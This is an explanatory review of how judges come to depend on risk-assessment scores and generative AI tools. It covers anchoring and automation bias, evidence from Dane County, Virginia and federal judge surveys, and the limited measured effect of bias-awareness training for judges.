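# Training and court rules meant to keep judges from over-relying on automated tools

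## Automated tools in court and how judges come to depend on them

Judges in many countries now use software for parts of their work. Some programs estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Others check filings, summarize case files or draft rulings. A human judge normally still makes the decision, but that protects the parties only if the judge examines the software's output, and people who work with automated advice often stop examining it. Courts, lawmakers and researchers have proposed remedies that include teaching judges about the problem, redesigning the tools and writing rules about their use.

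### Two families of tools

A risk assessment tool turns a few recorded facts about a defendant into a score. One of the best-known American examples is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which judges consult when deciding whether to release someone before trial. It adds up points for nine factors, such as age, charges and criminal record. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on such tools, the PSA's designers appear to have estimated the weight of each factor with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and then rounded the weights to whole numbers to make scoring easy. A cut-off turns the score into a category such as "high risk", and the judge receives a recommendation, for instance to release the defendant on a signature or to require cash bail.

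The cut-off for "high" risk is a choice about values more than statistics. Whether a 35% chance of a new offence counts as "high" depends on how one weighs jailing a person who would not have committed one against releasing a person who would.

These tools have real but limited predictive power. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and its commercial rival COMPAS, which found areas under the curve between 0.64 and 0.73. This measure is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a defendant who later misses court or reoffends than to one who does not. A coin flip would get 0.5. Judges who use these tools will therefore regularly see wrong scores.

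Judges also know relevant facts that are missing from the tool's data, such as a defendant's remorse or gang tattoo. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the tool's prediction as f(X), where X is the recorded facts, and the judge's as g(X, U, ε), where U is the relevant unrecorded facts and ε is noise, such as the judge's fatigue. A judge who departs from the score because of U may improve on it, but one who departs because of ε will probably do worse.

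Generative AI, the second family, produces text. In the simplest case, a judge types a question into a chatbot and reads the answer. Peluso Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, describes judges using such systems to do legal research, summarize case law and even draft judgments, and cites a UNESCO survey in which 44% of judicial operators used them for work.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate tool, the "Default Assistant", developed with the Los Angeles County Superior Court. It covers debt cases that the creditor stands to win because the defendant never responded. The software converts a scanned case file of about 55 pages to text and retrieves the pages most likely to bear on each legal requirement. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, extracts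 relevant quotations and tables, and the software discards any it cannot find in the original file. The model then uses the remaining evidence to write a recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation and citations. The team has tested this first version with law students but not yet with court staff.

Risk scores and generative systems fail in different ways. A risk score is a prediction, so nothing in the file can prove it wrong on the day of the hearing. A generative system can misstate the file, miss a document or present an invented precedent as fact (a "hallucination"), and a judge could catch any of these errors by checking. But the text doesn't show which parts need checking. As *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out, language models present fabrications in the same fluent, confident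 language as everything else, and readers mistake that fluency for reliability.

### How dependence arises

Early advice can influence a decision through anchoring, the pull that a number or proposal seen first exerts on a later judgment. In the classic demonstration, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune in front of students and then asked them what share of the members of the United Nations were African countries. Students who saw the wheel stop at 10 typically guessed 25%, while those who saw it stop at 65 typically guessed 45%. Controlled experiments have found anchoring in professional judges as well. Unlike the wheel, a risk score carries some information, so a judge should move towards it a little. Anchoring is any movement beyond what that information justifies, and judges cannot easily tell by introspection how much of their own movement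 is justified.

Next, the judge stops looking for other evidence. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. Peluso Lopes distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an omission error, the judge misses a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when a research system leaves out an important precedent. In a commission error, the judge follows the tool's output when other sources should have changed the decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of both kinds of error in aviation and monitoring tasks, and of automation bias in AI-assisted medical diagnosis. It says the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. The role of accountability gives some hope for courts, since judges sign their decisions and higher courts review them.

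Yet a tool can also make judges feel that they share responsibility for a decision. Peluso Lopes notes that a judge may even transfer that responsibility to the machine, and that official backing encourages this. Some US states, for example, require risk assessment tools at sentencing, which gives judges the impression that the tools are reliable. Popotas (2026), in *AI and Judicial Independence*, worries that the threat of personal liability would also press judges to follow AI recommendations, presumably because following the official system is easier to defend afterwards than overriding it.

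A heavy workload then makes it easier to accept a tool's output than to check it. At the Los Angeles court, staff attorneys have about four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements in each debt case, or less than five seconds a page for a 55-page file. The law students who later audited such files for Worledge and colleagues took 14 minutes on average. Peluso Lopes cites research in which people with a high mental load relied on an automated system even when they did not trust it much. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly write that people may accept output without verifying it when a task demands more time and attention than they have.

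Judges under pressure also accept what is put before them when no automated tool is involved. Worledge and colleagues sampled 92 requests for default judgment and found that the court had refused none on the grounds they checked, although six had defects that should have barred judgment altogether. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an older finding that judges in bail decisions said they weighed many factors but appeared to rely almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. A fair comparison would set judges who use tools against judges like these, not against an ideal judge who reads everything.

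Repetition may deepen the habit. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish single failures of judgment from "overdependence", a lasting pattern in which a person substitutes the system for their own thinking and gradually loses the skill to check it. For judges, this is still mostly a concern about the future. Much of the evidence on how people come to depend on automated tools is from other occupations, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that field studies of risk scores, which judges often override, do not so far suggest over-reliance. Those studies provide little evidence about generative AI, which could lead a busy judge to accept a whole draft rather than just a number.

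### What the judge is supposed to keep

Most of the proposed remedies aim to protect a judge's ability to form and justify a decision by their own reasoning when a tool has offered an answer. This ability can be called judicial cognitive autonomy, though the term is not settled. Popotas writes of "judicial autonomy", and so does Sivri (2025) in *AI-Assisted Judging*, a master's thesis that applies anchoring and automation bias to judges. Gulyamov (2026), writing about courts in Uzbekistan in *Preventive psychological preparation of judges for the implementation of artificial intelligence systems*, wants to reduce automation bias while maintaining judges' "professional autonomy". Paar (2026) makes a related point without the label, arguing that judging takes cognitive and evaluative work well beyond producing legal text.

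One of the three legal principles behind the idea is independence. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal, which lawyers usually read as protection from governments, the parties and senior judges. Peluso Lopes extends this to include protection from the companies that build legal software. If the developer of a precedent-search tool leaves out a line of cases that went against the developer's interests, a judge who relies on the tool will not know that anything is missing, and a private party will have shaped the decision.

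Another is the right to a reasoned judgment, which lawyers derive from Article 6 although its text does not mention it. Giving reasons informs the losing side and also acts as a check on the judge, because people who have to justify a decision often adjust it until it fits the justification. The check is much weaker when a judge adopts a recommendation and writes the reasons afterwards. Popotas therefore holds that a judge has to reason through the case, not just confirm an AI system's reasoning, and that the judgment should set out the judge's own reasoning.

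The remaining principle is the right to be heard by a judge. In a July 2025 report, Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, treated access to a human judge as necessary to the right to an independent and impartial tribunal. Peluso Lopes summarises research on procedural justice in which people valued the chance to put their case even when it was unlikely to change the result. If the judge has already decided the matter based on the score, the hearing gives them only the appearance of that chance.

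Autonomy in this sense has no agreed measure, and it differs from accuracy. A judge who always followed a tool that never erred would make no mistakes but would have no autonomy. Someone who cares only about outcomes would see no problem with this, while someone who cares about reasons and hearings would see a serious one. Experiments can measure how much judges rely on a tool, but they cannot resolve that disagreement.

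### Measuring reliance

Researchers classify reliance by whether the advice was correct and whether the person accepted it. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice in a case the person would have decided correctly without it. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice and then deciding the case wrongly. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

An invented example shows how these come apart from simple agreement. A tool answers a yes-or-no question in 100 cases and is right in 90. A judge working alone is right in 80, including 8 of the 10 that the tool gets wrong. Here is how that judge could fare with the tool at hand:

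| What the judge does | Agrees with tool | Right | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the tool | 74 | 80 | 0 | 18 |
| Always follows it | 100 | 90 | 8 | 0 |
| Accepts all correct advice, catches 4 errors | 96 | 94 | 4 | 0 |
| Departs from it in 4 cases where it is right | 96 | 86 | 8 | 4 |
| Accepts all correct advice, catches 8 errors | 92 | 98 | 0 | 0 |

(The 4 errors in the third row are among the 8 that the judge would have avoided alone.)

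A judge who always follows the tool gets ten more cases right than one who ignores it, so "trust the machine less" is poor advice on its own. A judge who catches four of its errors, and otherwise follows it, gets 94 right. Agreement then falls only from 100% to 96%, while errors fall from 10 to 6, a cut of 40%. The judge in the fourth row also agrees with the tool 96% of the time but makes 14 errors. An agreement rate alone is therefore a poor measure of over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, makes the same criticism of studies that count only how often people agree with an AI system or switch to its answer.

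Measured over-reliance also depends on the definition. What Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view counts every acceptance of wrong advice, so the judge who always follows the tool would score 10 instead of 8. The narrower definition leaves out the two cases the judge would have got wrong anyway, since the tool did no harm there, but applying it requires knowing what the judge would have decided alone. Worledge and colleagues estimated this by giving the same cases to a separate group without the assistant. Most experiments in the review instead had people decide first, then see the advice and revise. Deciding first is itself one of the proposed remedies, so these studies may find less over-reliance than there would be in a judge who sees the tool's answer immediately.

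Over-reliance is harder to measure in real courts. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have offended if released, so researchers often can't tell whether the judge decided correctly. They also don't know what the judge would have decided without the tool. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after COMPAS had rated him high risk. The state's Supreme Court accepted in 2016 that the score was only one factor among several, but as Peluso Lopes observes, no one can establish how much it affected the sentence. Laboratory studies avoid these problems but mostly test novices, who were the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. A result from crowd workers or law students is a reason to try a measure on judges, but much weaker evidence that it will work on them.

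The proposed measures run from the judge's own habits of mind to the rules of the court:

- bias-awareness training, which tells judges about anchoring and automation bias and their own susceptibility to them
- general courses in critical reasoning and in how AI works
- practice with the particular tool that a judge will use
- having judges reach a decision before they see the tool's answer
- interfaces that make checking quick, with citations, checklists or signals of confidence
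- warnings, changes to the default recommendation, and duties to give reasons
- court policies on generative AI

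## How often judges follow automated advice

Most people who propose such measures worry that judges accept automated advice too readily. Researchers have tested this mainly with risk scores, because courts have used them for years and record both the score and the judge's decision. Researchers know far less about generative AI, where much of the evidence comes from asking judges whether they use it.

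### The Dane County trial

The most rigorous test took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. When someone is in jail there after an arrest, a court commissioner holds a short hearing and chooses between cash bail and a "signature bond", which requires no payment up front. In the trial, a clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. Other staff calculated PSA scores for all of them, but gave the commissioner the printout only for even-numbered cases (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*).

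The printout showed two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. It also included a recommendation for either a signature bond or cash bail, which a separate formula derived from the scores and local policy. The commissioner also had a police affidavit, heard from both lawyers, and was free to ignore the printout.

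Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed 1,891 cases from the trial's first year. Their figures give the following rates at which the commissioner's decision matched the tool's recommendation:

| The tool recommended | Printout withheld | Printout shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
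| Either | 659 of 943 (70%) | 716 of 948 (76%) |

In the study in the bottom row, the commissioner agreed with the tool's recommendations 75.5% of the time with the printout and 70% of the time without it. The printout's measured influence is the difference, 5.6 percentage points (with a standard error of 2.0). The rest of the agreement would have happened anyway, presumably because the tool and the commissioner used many of the same facts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly give 70% as the rate at which judges who received the recommendations followed them.

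This difference also gives a rough upper limit on how often the commissioner over-relied on the tool, since over-reliance requires that the printout change the decision. If seeing a recommendation never made the commissioner less likely to choose it, the printout changed about 5.6% of decisions, or perhaps 10% allowing for chance, and some of those changes may have been improvements.

To find out whether decisions improved, the researchers compared how often two kinds of error occurred in each group: signature bonds for people who then missed court or committed a crime (false negatives), and cash bail for people who would have behaved well on a signature bond (false positives). Nobody can observe false positives directly, but the difference between the groups can be inferred. Random assignment makes the share of people who would behave well on a signature bond about the same in both groups,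 and each of these people either receives one or is a false positive. So if the share who receive a signature bond and behave well is one point higher in one group, the share of false positives there must be about one point lower.

The differences were tiny. In the version of the data that Imai and colleagues used, the commissioner granted 705 signature bonds in each group. Of these people, 211 in the group without the printout and 202 in the group with it committed a new crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of error for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. They also estimated that decisions made by the tool alone would have required cash bail unnecessarily more often than the commissioner's did, so following the tool more closely would probably have made the decisions worse.

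The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), covers all 30 months and again found a modest shift towards the recommendations. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, for example, 45% received signature bonds when the printout was available and 58% when it was not. Rates of new crime and missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly.

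They suspect outcomes stayed flat because the PSA did not sort people by risk very well in Dane County and because bail itself seems to have deterred hardly anyone. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave under one bail decision but not under another. If that is right, crime rates would have stayed about the same however much the commissioner relied on the tool, so the flat outcomes are weak evidence about reliance either way.

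### How many judges took part

This trial was very nearly a study of one person, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write of "judges". Commissioner Jason Hanson conducted the "overwhelming majority" of the hearings, according to a 2020 interim report by Greiner, Halen and colleagues, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*. The 1,891 cases therefore provide a fairly precise estimate of how one judicial officer responded to one tool, but little evidence of how much judges differ.

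Hanson called the PSA "the best tool I have". When the researchers asked how he would react if the printout turned out to have no effect on crime, missed court dates or time in jail, he said he would be "astonished". They later found more or less that result, so judges evidently can't rely on their own sense of whether a tool is helping.

Two other things Hanson told them suggest that the 5.6-point figure understates the tool's influence. He started with the score for missing court and the facts behind it, and paid less attention to the overall recommendation because he doubted that it rested on evidence. Ben-Michael and colleagues measured agreement with that recommendation, so they may have missed some of the influence of the scores. Hanson also believed that, as he got used to the tool, he got better at guessing roughly what it would have produced in the cases without a printout. If so,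 the tool influenced him in both groups, and the comparison between them understates its effect.

The setting probably encouraged him to take the printout seriously. He often asked the lawyers why they wanted something different from its recommendation, and he usually mentioned the printout when announcing his decision. If he forgot, staff often brought it up. Other Dane County judges could consult the same printouts when they reviewed bail later, but few did.

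### Sentencing in Virginia and Pennsylvania

Evidence from Virginia covers many more judges over a longer period. In the early 2000s the state added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies and sex offences. For nonviolent offenders, the aim was to divert many of those at low risk from jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants whose scores fell just on either side of a cut-off. These defendants are nearly alike, but the guidelines recommend diversion only for those on the lower-risk side, so a difference in their sentences can be attributed to the recommendation.

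The recommendations affected sentencing. Nonviolent offenders who just qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people for whom the guidelines recommended it. They also appeared to use the scores less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac interpret as a sign that judges did not find them useful. This is one of the few pieces of evidence on how reliance changes with experience, and it is evidence against the fear that judges grow steadily more dependent.

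Judges made many of the overrides out of leniency toward young defendants, not distrust of the prediction. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young defendants tend to get high scores. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they see young people as less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, and would have raised it by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Whether those overrides were mistakes depends on whether a sentence should be based only on risk.

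In Pennsylvania, judges seem to have ignored their sentencing tool almost completely. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) draws on interviews with 23 criminal judges and other court officials, who called the tool "useless" and "a waste of time". Their accounts may differ from what they did, but it would be odd for judges who relied heavily on a tool to describe it like that.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that lenient recommendations to bail judges in Kentucky increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases.

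### Which overrides improve decisions

A high override rate is reassuring only if judges override mistaken recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in one US city. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

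Part of the explanation seems to be which extra facts the judges acted on. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recount that the successful judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The unsuccessful ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which doesn't predict misconduct very well. In their framework, the successful judges were using relevant information that the tool lacked, while the unsuccessful ones were responding to noise. The sample had only 62 judges, and very few of them were successful, so this is suggestive at best.

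For most of these judges, under-reliance was the bigger problem. In Dane County, however, the tool would have done worse than the commissioner. The two findings are compatible because the studies covered different courts and judges and measured accuracy differently. A training course that only made judges more sceptical could therefore help in one courthouse and do harm in another.

Overrides can also be unfair. Stevenson and Doleac found that in the Virginia courts where risk scores had the most influence, judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with black defendants who had the same score.

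Judges' incentives also affect how often they follow a tool's advice, regardless of how much they trust it. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. Several Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a judge suffers far more for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have. A low score may therefore give judges political cover for leniency, just as a high score gives them cover for detention. Teaching judges about automation bias would probably not change much if they follow scores for political cover, since they may already know that a score could be wrong.

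### Experiments outside the courtroom

Laboratory studies rarely involve judges, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe two that concern risk scores. In one, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. This figure partly reflects how often participants and the algorithm disagreed, since participants who already agreed with the advice had nothing to change. In the other, Green and Chen found that people who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than people who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm, so on average they would have done better to defer to it more.

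Legal professionals may be more willing to use automated advice than they admit. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, ran three survey experiments in late 2022 with 1,019 people who had worked in policing or law, including some judges. They measured trust both by asking about it and by observing how far participants used advice from different sources in invented cases.

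When predicting whether someone would reoffend, participants gave more weight to an algorithm than to their peers or an experienced judge. When deciding on warrants that involved facial recognition, they relied on an algorithm more than on eyewitnesses or anonymous informants. For sentencing, they treated an algorithm's advice much like a judge's, and relied most on prosecutors and experienced probation officers. Yet their written comments were sceptical of algorithms.

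This is a problem for any study that relies on what judges say about AI, including the Pennsylvania interviews. It is not evidence of over-reliance, though, because giving an algorithm more weight than an anonymous informant may be sensible. The participants were also deciding hypothetical cases, and the results may not hold for judges because the sample mixed them with police officers, paralegals and law students.

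### Is there over-reliance?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue that the evidence "does not suggest over-reliance" and should calm fears of automation bias. They point to the null result in Dane County, the frequent overrides and the declining influence of the Virginia scores. They also cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which found somewhat lower incarceration and reoffending where courts used risk tools. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the meta-analysis adds little evidence for or against over-reliance.

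For risk scores, their conclusion seems about right as a description of the average judge. Judges in Virginia and Pennsylvania do not appear to have stopped thinking for themselves. But "does not suggest" is weaker than "rules out", and the null result is especially weak evidence, because the total number of errors would also have stayed the same if the Dane County printout had corrected some decisions and spoiled about as many others. Every spoiled decision would have been a case of over-reliance. The trial suggests that there were few such cases, because the printout changed few decisions of any kind, but it cannot show that there were none. The agreement rate of 76% is also inconclusive, since it is compatible with too much reliance or too little.

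It is more doubtful whether the conclusion applies to other tools. A risk score summarizes a few facts, most of which the judge can see anyway. An experienced judge has an opinion about those facts before looking at the score, and can disregard the score without losing time. Nearly all the evidence also comes from the United States, where many judges face elections and the public has argued about these tools for years. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge that good studies cover only a few tools in a few places, and call for more research on how overrides change over time.

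The review also deliberately leaves out tools that find legal sources or generate documents. Judges may well rely on these more. A judge who rejects a draft ruling has to write another one, whereas a judge can reject a risk score and decide immediately. A draft also supplies reasons, so the judge has less need to work out their own.

### Generative AI on the bench

The best figures on how many judges use these newer systems come from a survey of US federal judges led by researchers at Northwestern University. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, drew a random sample of 502 judges from the 1,738 then serving in four types of court, and 112 of them replied in December 2025. The survey listed twelve AI products, from general chatbots such as ChatGPT to research services built for lawyers, and asked how often judges used each in their work:

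| Most frequent use of any listed tool | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Weekly or daily | 22.4% |
| Monthly | 19.6% |
| Rarely | 19.6% |
| Never | 38.4% |

Just over 60% of the judges had used at least one AI tool, but about a third of those users did so only rarely. Judges preferred specialized legal products to general chatbots. The most common use was legal research, reported by 30% of judges, followed by document review at 15.5%. A larger share, 39.8%, reported that others in their chambers used AI for legal research. A judge can therefore rely on AI indirectly, through a clerk's memo.

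With 112 replies, the sampling error alone is about plus or minus nine percentage points. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to respond, and only six appeals court judges replied. The answers are a year old, and use has probably grown since. The figures still show that many federal chambers had used AI by the end of 2025, but that most did not use it routinely.

In the same survey, 45.5% of judges said their court administration had not provided any AI training, and another 15.7% weren't sure. Three out of four judges who were offered training attended it, so lack of interest does not seem to be the obstacle. About a quarter of judges had no official policy on AI in their chambers, and a fifth formally prohibited its use.

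Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* covers a report on state judges from the National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that supports state judiciaries. The report set out to study early adopters of generative AI, so every participating judge used it. They found it most useful for administrative work, such as planning training events and drafting speeches, though some also used it to summarize long filings or draft written work.

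None of this measures how much judges depend on the tools. A judge can use a research tool every day and still control the decision by reading each case it finds before citing it. The Northwestern survey would count a judge who had used a chatbot only once as a rare user, even if that judge depended on it completely, by having it write a ruling and signing the ruling unchecked. The task also matters, because a poor suggestion for a speech harms nobody's case, while a summary that omits the defendant's best argument could decide one.

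Awareness of the risks is also a poor guide to whether judges will follow automated advice. Many of the federal judges worried about hallucinations and losing their own skills, and Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) reports similar worries, along with concerns about confidentiality, in research by the law professor Amy Cyphert. But the professionals Kennedy and colleagues tested were also sceptical, and they still used the advice.

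The surveys also did not record whether the output that judges accepted was right. Occasionally a failure becomes public. In 2025, two judges acknowledged that staff had used AI tools to help draft court orders that contained errors, according to the news site PYMNTS. Such cases show that bad output can get past everyone in a judge's chambers, but not how often this happens, because unnoticed errors are not counted.

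## Teaching judges about their own biases

The most obvious remedy is to tell judges about the problem. A typical bias-awareness course is short and nontechnical. An instructor describes a bias, demonstrates it with an exercise that fools most participants, and presents research showing that professionals have it too. Courts have run such courses for years, mostly on racial and other social biases. New York and California require sitting judges and practicing lawyers to take classes on eliminating bias, as Peluso Lopes notes in *Debiasing Strategies and Judicial Decision-Making* (2025).

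A course like this can change a decision only if the judge learns that the bias exists, notices when it is operating, wants to correct for it, and corrects by the right amount. Most courses teach that the bias exists and leave the rest to the judge. Peluso Lopes complains that they often make people aware of their shortcomings without telling them what to do next.

Peluso Lopes sorts the possible remedies using three categories from the psychologist Richard Larrick. Motivational strategies give people a reason to try harder, such as having to account for their decisions, and they work only if people already know how to decide well. Cognitive strategies teach people a better way of thinking. Technological strategies provide outside help, such as a checklist, a decision aid or a statistical model that replaces human judgment. A course that only warns judges about their biases is in effect motivational,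 because it assumes that they will know what to do once they care.

Under this classification, a risk score is itself a technological remedy for judges' biases. A judge who responds to a lecture on automation bias by ignoring the score therefore returns to the unaided judgment that the score was supposed to improve.

### Experience offers little protection

Judges weigh evidence for a living, so they might need such training less than other people. To test this, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich gave 167 federal magistrate judges problems designed to trigger five common cognitive illusions, including anchoring (*Inside the Judicial Mind*, 2001).

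In the anchoring problem, a delivery truck had badly injured the plaintiff, the company admitted liability, and the judge only had to set the damages. Half of the judges first had to rule on a motion to dismiss the case because it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The motion was frivolous and nearly all of them denied it. Considering the low number still lowered their awards, which averaged $882,000, 29% less than the $1,249,000 average among judges who never saw the motion, according to a later article by the same researchers, *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015).

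*Implicit Bias in Judicial Decision Making* (Wistrich and Rachlinski 2017) reports a larger effect among administrative law judges, who had to decide how much to compensate a secretary for the anguish of a wrongful firing. The secretary testified about seeing a similar case on a "court TV show". The judges' median award was $6,250 when the testimony gave no figure for the award on television, and $50,000 when it mentioned $415,300. The researchers also showed the testimony to a group of appellate judges. All of them said that it was inadmissible, but 87% thought that admitting it would be a harmless error, so most of them underestimated how much an irrelevant number could affect an award.

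Some of these judges may have reacted reasonably. A motion claiming that a case is worth little might be a hint that it is, and a large award on television might suggest that such injuries are serious. To rule this out, in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), the psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack used numbers that could not carry information about the case.

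*Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reviews these experiments. In one, practicing German judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman who had shoplifted for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, and were clearly told that the number had been chosen at random. Those who saw the higher number gave longer sentences.

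Some participants might not have believed that the number was random, so in another experiment participants threw dice to get the number themselves. The researchers had loaded the dice to give three or nine. Afterwards 79% said that the result was irrelevant to their sentence, but the higher throw again led to higher sentences. Rachlinski and colleagues describe the dice-throwers as judges, but according to Englich they were junior lawyers with some courtroom experience. The evidence on experienced judges comes from the experiment in which participants were told that the number was random.

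Experience did not reduce anchoring in any of this German work. Specialists in criminal law felt surer of their sentences than other participants did, but their confidence was unrelated to how much the anchor had influenced them. Rachlinski and colleagues cite other research in which experience weakened anchoring without eliminating it, so it may help in some settings. All of these experiments used invented cases, with no real defendant or appeal court.

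### Where a warning can fail

Englich's explanation of anchoring suggests why a judge would have trouble noticing it. A judge comparing a case with a proposed sentence of nine months briefly considers whether nine months might be right and recalls facts that would justify it. Those facts then come to mind more easily when the judge chooses a sentence. The researchers tested this by having legal professionals throw the dice and then sort words as incriminating or exculpatory. Those who had thrown the high number recognized incriminating words faster than those who had thrown the low one. If this account is right, the anchor's influence feels to the judge like good reasons, so introspection will not reveal it.

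Judges may also see no need to correct themselves, since they can agree with a lecture on bias and still conclude that it applies to other judges. When Wistrich, Rachlinski and their colleagues asked 36 judges to rank themselves on avoiding racial bias in their decisions, 35 put themselves above the median, though at most 18 could be above it.

Wistrich and Rachlinski point out that people can often tell which way a bias pushes them but not how hard. A judge who tries to correct for a bias may therefore correct too little, too much, or when there was nothing to correct. Monitoring oneself also takes up attention that the judge needs for the facts and the law.

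Direct tests of warnings are discouraging. Englich cites laboratory research in which neither warning people about anchoring beforehand nor motivating them to be accurate reduced the effect, though the participants were not legal professionals. Rachlinski and colleagues also conclude that a mere warning does little.

Wistrich and Rachlinski give an example with a different kind of error. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A majority of undergraduates still said 10 cents even with a hint that the answer was not 10 cents. Florida trial judges, who were given no hint, averaged only 1.23 correct answers on three questions of this type.

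Rachlinski and colleagues tried something more substantial than a warning on 242 judges at a conference in Ohio. The judges set damages for a teacher who had lost an arm. In different versions of the case, the teacher mentioned a television award of $150,000, one of $10 million, or one with no amount. Half of the judges also read about three real awards: $214,000 for a lost thumb, $1.05 million for an amputated leg and back pain, and $11 million for quadriplegia with brain damage. The researchers hoped that these would give judges a realistic sense of scale and so work as an "inoculant". These were the median awards among the 226 judges who named a figure:

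| | $150,000 mentioned | No amount mentioned | $10 million mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the real awards | $500,000 | $750,000 | $1,000,000 |
| With the real awards | $750,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The low number still lowered the median by $250,000. The gap between the high number and no number disappeared, but only because the median with no number rose to match the median with the high number. The real awards seem to have acted as anchors themselves. The researchers call the method "at best, only partly successful". Another of their statistical analyses found no clear effect of the high number in the first place.

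Counter-anchors seem to have similar limits more generally. Palo Alto University quotes an analysis of anchoring in legal proceedings that found they work to some extent but don't substantially reduce the effect of the main anchor.

### What court programs have measured

An evaluation of bias training can measure whether participants liked it, learned anything, changed their attitudes, or decided cases differently. The parties to a case benefit only if judges decide differently, but most of the evidence from courts is about whether participants liked the training and whether they learned anything.

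The best-documented programs for judges concern implicit bias, meaning attitudes and stereotypes that influence people without their awareness. The National Center for State Courts helped three states develop courses on it. *Helping Courts Address Implicit Bias* (Casey, Warren and colleagues, 2012) evaluates these courses. California made a one-hour documentary with scientists and judges. Minnesota showed the film to its courts' racial fairness committee in a session with a lecture and group discussions. North Dakota brought in a judge and a social psychologist to teach at its judicial conference. The courses also introduced participants to the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which measures, for example, whether someone is faster at pairing good words with white faces than with black faces.

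| | California | Minnesota | North Dakota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 hour | 2.5 hours | 4 hours |
| Audience | Judges, lawyers and court staff | Committee of judges, lawyers and others | Mostly judges |
| Satisfaction | 93% satisfied | 82% rated the content highly | 84% satisfied |
| Use at work | 90% planned to apply it | 81% rated its applicability highly | 97% planned to apply it |
| Knowledge questions with more correct answers afterwards | 5 of 5 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
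| Effect on decisions | No data | No data | No data |

The groups were small. The satisfaction figures come from 60 people in California, 16 in Minnesota and 32 in North Dakota, and the knowledge figures come from 71, 17 and 35 people in those states, respectively.

Participants liked the courses but did poorly on questions about what they had learned. In North Dakota, where almost everyone who took the test was a judge, 97% said they would apply the material. But when asked which of several techniques had been shown to limit implicit bias, only 40% chose the right answer, up from 23% before the course. The share was even lower on three other questions. The evaluators admit that some of the questions were confusing, so these scores probably understate what participants learned. Even so, judges who could not pick out an effective technique from a list would probably struggle to apply it.

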